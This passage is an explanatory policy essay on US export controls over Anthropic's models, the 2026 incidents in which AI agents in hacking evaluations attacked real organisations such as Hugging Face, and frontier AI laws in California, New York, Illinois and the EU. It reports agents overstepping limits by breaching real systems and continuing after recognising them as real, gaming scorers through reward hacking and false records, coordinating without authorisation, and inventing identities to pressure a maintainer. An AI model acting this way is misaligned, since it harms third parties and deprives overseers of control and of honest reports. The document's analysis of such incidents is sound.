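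Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which let him act without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a broader restriction. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

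According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows these letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that finds software flaws would interest a foreign intelligence agency, and Mayer Brown accepts that the concern has a factual basis. But the provision applies only to listed countries, and Lutnick's order also covered a Canadian programmer and a Japanese hospital. The government could answer, though it has not done so publicly, that online customers can easily fake their location and employer, so only a worldwide rule would keep Chinese intelligence out.

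The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the 2018 export law and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had first consulted other departments and given public notice, as the same section requires for identifying such a technology. Kessler's testimony suggests that Commerce had not consulted other departments about the letter, though he was discussing the rules for "is informed" letters, not this section.

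The next problem is identifying the controlled item. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something. A file of weights fits this definition fairly well, since anyone who has it can run the model. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law, but a control on them would affect only the people who handle them, such as Anthropic's foreign researchers. The company might need some of those researchers to repair its safeguards.

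Lutnick's letter covered customers as well, so Commerce had to treat the use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is doubtful. A foreigner inside the United States receives a deemed export only if someone "releases" technology or source code to them. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable customer sends questions and receives answers but never sees the weights or the code.

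The government's own past advice was the obstacle to cutting off customers abroad. BIS had issued opinions on computing over the internet in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies widely relied on them. According to Mayer Brown's summary of the common position, a person who uses software remotely has not received an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. As with rented chips, BIS reasoned that the provider isn't sending the customer anything the rules control. A person who rents time on an American company's engineering software gets the results of a calculation, while the program stays where it was. The opinions were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent his letter. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have power over remote use.

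Commerce has two plausible replies. One is that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, from which a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct part of the source code. But the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an ordinary chat a release.

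The other reply is to treat some of the answers as technology. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer containing the information needed for a cyberattack could fall under the EAR, because the rules already cover some hacking tools. This would connect Fable to the intrusion-software controls, and I think it is the government's most promising theory. But it would hardly apply to harmless answers, such as a summary of a contract. It would also bring in the exclusion the researchers won in 2017 for information shared to report flaws. To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and that depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

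Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called its legal basis plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written after Bloomberg published the text, is more sceptical. By both accounts, Commerce has a stronger legal case for controlling model weights than for controlling customers' access. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit makes speech claims and also objects to treating access as an export, but Lutnick lifted the requirement a week after the company sued.

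### PGP and Mythos compared

The government needed to write only to Anthropic, which turned off Fable and Mythos for existing customers within hours. Nobody could recall PGP once copies had reached other countries, and convicting Phil Zimmermann would not have removed the program from foreign computers. Hosted AI is therefore much easier to control than encryption software was.

A provider can also repair a hosted model for all its customers at once. Every Fable customer had Anthropic's new classifier from the first day of the relaunch. Export-grade encryption, by contrast, outlasted the export limits by many years because each server's owner had to remove it separately.

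Like the encryption controls, the June order was aimed at foreigners but also affected Americans, because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. A provider with time to prepare could check identities, as cryptocurrency exchanges do, so the problem came more from the order taking effect immediately than from hosted AI in general. According to Baran, more than 100 security researchers objected that the shutdown was hampering defensive work.

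The order also cut off only one company's products. An attacker who lost Fable on 12 June could switch that evening to GPT-5.5, or to a Chinese model that Lutnick could not restrict. William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls during the encryption dispute of the 1990s, describes this as an old problem in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He argues that strict controls encourage customers to switch suppliers and foreign companies to develop substitutes, citing encryption, fast computers and semiconductors among his examples. He thinks weak controls fail too, because adversaries then get the technology, and he doubts that any technical fix will be permanent.

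Reinsch's argument is about years of lost sales, so an 18-day shutdown does little to test it. For the flaws in Amazon's report, substitutes already existed, but the full abilities of Mythos 5 may have had no equal in June. Open-weight models were some months behind, so withholding Mythos 5 could have given defenders some time. The advantage of a single host also depends on the weights staying secret. If a thief copied Mythos's weights and passed them on, Commerce's orders to Anthropic would not affect anyone who had the file and a suitable server.

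### Rules and voluntary reviews since July

The June executive order is still the main framework for new models. It provides for reviews before release and for developers to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. When a congressman asked what would make the next company take part, Kessler replied that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, according to S&P Global. A company that expects a letter if it declines will not see the review as entirely voluntary. Kessler expected more government rules on model releases but told the committee that he did not equate more regulation with more national security.

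Anthropic has promised more than the order calls for. It will give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models, assign staff to work with the testers and provide computing power for their research. It also wants Congress to turn the arrangement into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

The November 2026 chip rule did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export, though its limits on rented computing moved towards treating it as one. Holland & Knight point out that the rule can also apply when a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but provides AI models to a Chinese company. A Singaporean business that rents a large number of American chips to host a chatbot for Chinese firms could therefore bring the data centre it uses under the licence requirement, even if nobody trains a model there.

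BIS also gave itself the power to send "is informed" letters. WilmerHale explains that BIS can now tell companies, individually or by amending the EAR, that they need a licence to send specified items to particular people or places.

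## AI agents that caused harm without a human wrongdoer

In June 2026 the US government feared that foreign hackers would use AI models to break into computers. Within two months, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed that AI agents taking tests of their hacking skills had attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations without anyone telling them to. These incidents are the main evidence for the causal reading of "differ in kind", under which AI can cause harm in a way that encryption and cryptocurrency cannot.

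### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret data called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

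Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in question could not be used to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate the agents' conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells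 to the public.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live dataset service. They gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's computers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach three days later. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI had received warnings before then. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

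### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues judged the agents' motives mostly from their chains of thought, the text a model generates while working out what to do. This text is the best evidence available, but it may not fully reflect what caused an action.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI reported more simply that the agents looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% mainly sought information about the scorer or access to its code, and about 30% mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. They also thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

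Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so their concern was the scorer. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the permitted flaw. OpenAI had never set up that check, so an agent could have cheated successfully by submitting the flag it had calculated, without attacking Hugging Face.

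The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept its access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

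None of this suggests the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions to answer. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records that the agents had created while practising ways to fool the scorer, though all the examples they found were small tests.

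### Incidents at Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models were looking for a hidden flag in a fictional network. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular.

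Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
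- An unreleased research model broke into a third company, worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. In 10 of 122 runs with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total, according to AISI figures quoted by Cyber Daily. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of them to an agent running on Mythos 5 and a couple to one running on GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a case in which agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), states that the attempts failed and that no real-world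 harm is known to have resulted.

On 20 October, about 40 agents run by a research company, Trajectory Labs, began probing Epoch AI's live website. Trajectory Labs had asked them for official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and had repeatedly told them never to give up, but it had not told them to attack the site. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, the agents looked for administrators' login details and sometimes posed as Epoch AI staff. Some returned to the real site after the researchers had given them a local copy to work on. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

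| Test | Internet access | Instructions | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Blocked, but agents got through | Use only the specified flaw | Breach of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Open by mistake | This is a simulation with no internet | Breaches of three organisations |
| AISI, July 2026 | Provided on purpose | No list of forbidden actions online | 19 unsanctioned actions, all unsuccessful |
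| Trajectory Labs, October 2026 | Available | Never give up on an impossible task | Repeated probing of Epoch AI's website |

### Earlier programs that did damage unattended

Software had caused damage without supervision long before 2026. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He did not mean it to disable anything. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was often enough that computers filled up with copies and slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

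Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's later order, staff had installed new trading software on seven of the company's eight servers. The eighth still had an old routine that nobody had used for years. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about an error, but nobody acted on them. A signal meant for the new software then set off the old routine, which kept placing trades because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. As a result, 212 orders turned into about four million trades. Staff then removed the new software from the seven working servers, so those ran the old routine too.

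The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. The contract paid out money before it updated the investor's balance, and in June 2016 this flaw let somebody take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. A month later, most of Ethereum's users adopted a change to the blockchain that returned the money.

Software had caused harm without a wrongdoer before AI agents did, but only in one of these three cases, Knight Capital's. Morris meant to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to do so, not that he intended to cause damage. Whoever emptied The DAO did so deliberately. Knight's loss is much closer to the Hugging Face breach, since a company's own machines did something nobody there wanted, after staff had missed the warnings.

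The proposed difference is whether the fault can be traced to specific code. In all three cases, a programmer could point to it: the one-in-seven rule, the abandoned routine, or the order of two steps in a contract. OpenAI's engineers could not do the same when an agent attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had written code telling it to attack.

### Written and learned behaviour

OpenAI's report contains the best evidence that the agents had learned this behaviour. The company trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring program may not detect how the model got its result. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a good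 score. In another, the agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the computer, changed the time, and again received a good score.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that reward hacking had increased during the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. In one run, agents increasingly probed computer systems that were off limits. Agents communicated without authorisation about as often as before, but the more serious forms of this, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this developed because it had also trained models to work together through an approved tool.

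Impossible tasks seem to have brought out what the agents had learned. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

These figures are consistent with the explanation that training had rewarded agents for finding another way when the permitted one failed. They do not prove it, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model trained without those rewards. Nobody outside the company has checked the training evidence, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover it. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to examine such causes after serious incidents.

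The agents also developed ways of working together that nobody had designed. They set up personal mailboxes, let one another veto risky steps, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some ruined their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Morris's worm reached thousands of computers, but on each one it followed the same rules he had written.

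Faulty scoring in training resembles a programming error in that OpenAI can identify the faulty tasks and change them. But a faulty score makes an action more likely without specifying it, so correcting the score is a less certain fix than deleting code. Knight Capital could have deleted the old routine and been sure that it would never run again. After OpenAI corrects the scoring and retrains the model, it still has to test whether the tendency has gone, and a test may miss the circumstances in which it would return.

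Written instructions still influence a model. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. But the ExploitGym instructions had told agents which flaw to use, and hundreds of them looked for a way around that rule. A conventional program cannot look for a way around its own code, even when the code does something its author did not want.

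Learned misbehaviour is also older than the 2026 incidents. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points. The same kind of fault did real damage in 2026 because the agents could write working attacks and reach other people's computers, while the earlier program could only move a boat on a screen.

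### Misconfigured tests and human choices

Sceptics reply that people caused these incidents by setting up the tests badly. This explains Anthropic's three breaches well, and the company considers them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' aims. In November 2026 Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the models had not overcome any safeguards. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. One contractor's mistakes may have caused all of these incidents, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than four unrelated cases would be.

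Misconfiguration explains less about the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had blocked internet access and its agents got past the block. AISI had deliberately provided internet access, though Out-Law notes that AISI listed this among five factors that may have contributed, along with disabled safeguards and not telling the agents what they must not do online.

People also chose the goals, but a goal leaves open how to reach it. They asked for a flag, and in the Trajectory Labs experiment they told the agents never to stop trying. A manager who tells a clerk to get a contract signed by Friday has not asked him to forge the signature. Likewise, nobody at AISI had asked an agent to invent people and use them to put pressure on a volunteer. This argument is strongest where the agent had reason to know better, as when Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and kept going. It is weaker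 for Mythos 5, which had been told that everything around it was fictional.

Ordinary security would probably have prevented the harm in the Hugging Face case. If staff had stopped the ExploitGym run after the alert of 27 June and kept it off until they understood the agents' behaviour, the July attack would not have happened. OpenAI's own recommendations include familiar measures such as giving each system only the access it needs. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company also concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as of security. Whether a harm was preventable is also a separate question from how it came about, since better procedures would have saved Knight Capital too.

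Good safeguards can make such behaviour rare, but rare behaviour still matters when companies run agents in huge numbers. If each run has a probability *p* of a serious incident, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *N* runs is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 give a *p* of about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would carry a 35% chance of at least one incident, and 100,000 runs about 99%. If safeguards made *p* a hundred times smaller, a million runs would still carry a 35% chance. These figures are only illustrative because they assume that runs are independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same faulty scenario, and OpenAI's agents were not independent once they began recruiting one another.

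Nobody outside the companies can yet say how many incidents came mainly from bad configuration. Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue agents, has collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions between July 2025 and September 2026 that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of these reports fully disclosed the root cause, and that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

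### Whether anyone lost control

OpenAI's agents went on acting against its wishes for at least twelve days in July, mostly because nobody had recognised what they were doing. Once OpenAI connected them to the breach on 20 July, it blocked the test within hours. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, though six days later they found one more version still in use. This was an accident that people noticed late, rather than a loss of control in which operators cannot readily stop a system. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about avoiding automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people.

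Partial repairs were less effective than the shutdown. After OpenAI cleaned up its systems on 5 and 6 July, agents set up new ways to communicate within two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator control of an internal service. New agents could rediscover or pick up what earlier ones had learned, so neither group needed a plan to survive the clean-up.

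The known damage was also limited. Companies lost credentials, private code and some data, and their staff spent time on repairs. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the publicly known financial losses are far smaller than Knight Capital's. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called it "a major warning shot". That judgment concerns what more capable agents might do. The investigation did not cover whether these agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

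## How laws define a hazard specific to AI

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law that listed a model escaping its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Such laws are useful evidence on the legal reading of "differ in kind" because their drafters had to specify the harms they had in mind.

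### Catastrophic risk in three states

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, contains a definition of "catastrophic risk" with two parts. One part is about size: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The other is about how the harm happens. The frontier model must contribute materially to it by doing at least one of these things:

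1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause describes misuse. The clauses on unsupervised conduct and evading control can apply when no person intended any harm, so California's legislators accepted something close to the causal reading. But if hackers closely supervise a model while using it to attack a power grid, the attack doesn't clearly fit any of the three clauses, even though this was the kind of misuse the US government feared in June 2026.

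The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general model trained on broad data). It therefore tests marginal risk against a fixed baseline. A developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to another company's model, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss, so small increases in risk can't accumulate unnoticed through such comparisons. But the exclusion applies only to information, not to an agent's actions.

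The law's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it would probably have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state can't stop a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

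New York and Illinois now use California's definition of catastrophic risk. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how an amendment replaced that term with California's. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

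Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day. It differs mainly in its duties, since it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

### The same clauses without the word "model"

One can test how much of this is specific to AI by replacing "frontier model" with "encryption product" or "cryptocurrency protocol" and checking whether each clause could still apply.

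| Clause | Encryption product | Cryptocurrency protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses | Possible, if a widely used product fails | Yes, for losses |
| Expert-level help with a weapon | No, it hides messages but supplies no expertise | No, it moves money but supplies no expertise |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or crime | No, it only processes the data a user gives it | Doubtful, since contracts run unsupervised but a person normally starts the theft |
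| Evading the control of developer or user | No | Doubtful, if the developer gave up control on purpose |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes, for published ciphers | Yes, for published code |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring | No | No |

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, an amount above the financial threshold. But the theft would not meet the amended definition's requirement for how the harm happened, because people planned and directed it.

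The word "evading" narrows the clause on control. If legislators had written "operating outside the control of its developer", the clause would have covered every downloaded copy of PGP, the unalterable Tornado Cash pools and every open-weight model run at home. "Evading" suggests that someone had control, or was trying to exercise it, and that the system got around them. Ordinary software rarely does this unless somebody designed it to.

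Computer worms come closest to meeting the clause on unsupervised attacks. NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. An unsupervised cyberattack on this scale therefore happened before today's AI agents existed. However, NotPetya was built to do damage, while SB 53 places duties on companies whose products have mostly legitimate uses.

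The exclusion for public information would have helped Philip Karn in the 1990s, because the code on his disk was already in a published book.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

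Without the opening phrase, this definition would cover a lot of other software. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including private keys. It affected roughly half a million trusted websites, because so many businesses had built their services on the same library. The EU also has a size-based category for stablecoins. Under MiCA, a token can be classed as "significant" and face stricter rules if it meets at least three of seven criteria, such as having more than 10 million holders or being worth more than €5 billion.

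The EU definition therefore limits systemic risk to AI mostly by stipulation, but the Act's introductory recitals mention dangers that are harder to find elsewhere, such as models that copy themselves or escape human control. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice under which developers should assess loss of control, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The definition is also relative to the frontier. A model can match the frontier one year and fall well behind it two years later while remaining just as able to help an attacker. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the list of systemic-risk models may change as the technology advances and society adapts, which makes sense only if defenders do adapt.

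The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer above it can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rule from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which still allows classification by measured abilities or by designation.

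Since August 2025, developers of systemic-risk models have also had to test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act exempts many free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU requires developers to reduce the risks, whereas California mainly requires them to publish a plan and follow it.

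### Training compute as a proxy for danger

All four laws determine which models they cover by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Calculations aren't dangerous in themselves. In late 2025, Bitcoin miners were making around 10^21 attempts a second to find a valid hash. Even if each attempt counts as only one calculation, they passed 10^26 calculations in about 28 hours.

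Legislators chose training compute partly because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and partly because it is a practical measure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU reasons that developers plan training well in advance and so should know beforehand that they will cross the threshold. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until training is at least partly finished. Outsiders can also sometimes check compute from the number of chips a developer used and how long they ran.

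A high threshold also spares small companies. If an H100 averages 40% of its maximum of 989.5 trillion calculations a second, the number of chip-hours needed to reach 10^26 is

10^26 / (0.4 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million.

At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, and reaching the EU's threshold costs about $14 million. Few university laboratories could afford either.

Thresholds based on training compute miss some dangerous models. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier at its release, but its training used about a third of the compute set by the EU's lower threshold. Distillation lets a developer benefit from another company's computing without repeating it. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier ones if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended law does not. The state laws also cover only models "designed for generality of output",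 so a specialised biology model could be dangerous without falling under them.

The state laws also do not cover someone who downloads a frontier model's weights and trains out the safeguards, even though this makes the model more dangerous. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

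Over time, the thresholds also cover models that add little risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 calculations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary products by then. A developer with poor data or methods can also use that many calculations to train a mediocre model and still have to publish risk assessments for it.

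Researchers disagree about how serious these errors are. In a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, but shouldn't determine what protections they need. Sara Hooker argued the same year, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to rely on. Both arguments support testing models' abilities wherever possible. Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger for laws like California's, where a developer whose model crosses the line by mistake has to do some paperwork. Mistakes are more serious under the limits on computer and chip exports, where crossing a threshold can mean losing a sale.

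The same threshold doesn't show that models below it are safe. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### Regulating uses instead

Newsom had made a similar objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut a model down completely. In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a large system would face strict rules even for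 basic tasks.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later, with the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Newsom's objection to the threshold still applied, but SB 53 required much less of developers whose models crossed it.

The alternative is to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Montana went furthest in this direction with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025). When state or local restrictions on the lawful private use of "computational resources" infringe property or speech rights, the act requires them to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test resembles strict scrutiny in free-speech law. The 40-bit limit on encryption exports, for which the National Research Council found no analytical basis, would have had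 trouble passing it.

The Montana law lists cryptography and machine learning together among the resources it protects, and so in effect rejects a separate legal category for AI. But organisations that let certain AI systems control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk-management policy, which is the law's one duty specific to AI. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to require that such systems can be shut down. The law binds only state and local government, so it can't block a federal export control. A disclosure law like California's might well survive under it, because publishing a safety plan doesn't stop anyone from using a model.

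The case for relying on existing law goes back to the early internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the federal judge Frank Easterbrook argued against treating computer networks as a separate legal subject. He pointed out that courts decide the many cases involving horses under the general law of contracts, property and injuries. He also thought legislators were especially likely to make mistakes when technology was changing quickly. The National Research Council took a compatible view of encryption that year, recommending penalties for using it in crimes.

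Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz applied the idea to AI in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). Fraud committed with a model is still fraud, and laws on consumer protection, civil rights and hacking don't exempt people who use AI to break them. Prosecutors can therefore pursue the wrongdoer without making every developer prove that its product is safe. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in lighter rules for developers, but the argument is strong for ordinary misuse such as cloning someone's voice to steal their savings, which is already illegal.

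Courts can also adapt older rules to new products. In May 2025 the Florida judge who declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech let product-liability claims against its developer proceed. The EU has updated its product-liability law to explicitly include software as a product, and the new rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. This law covers faulty encryption programs as well as faulty AI models, so it extends liability to AI without giving AI its own category.

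Rules on uses aren't always lighter, though. Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement law based on notices to consumers.

### Whether liability is enough

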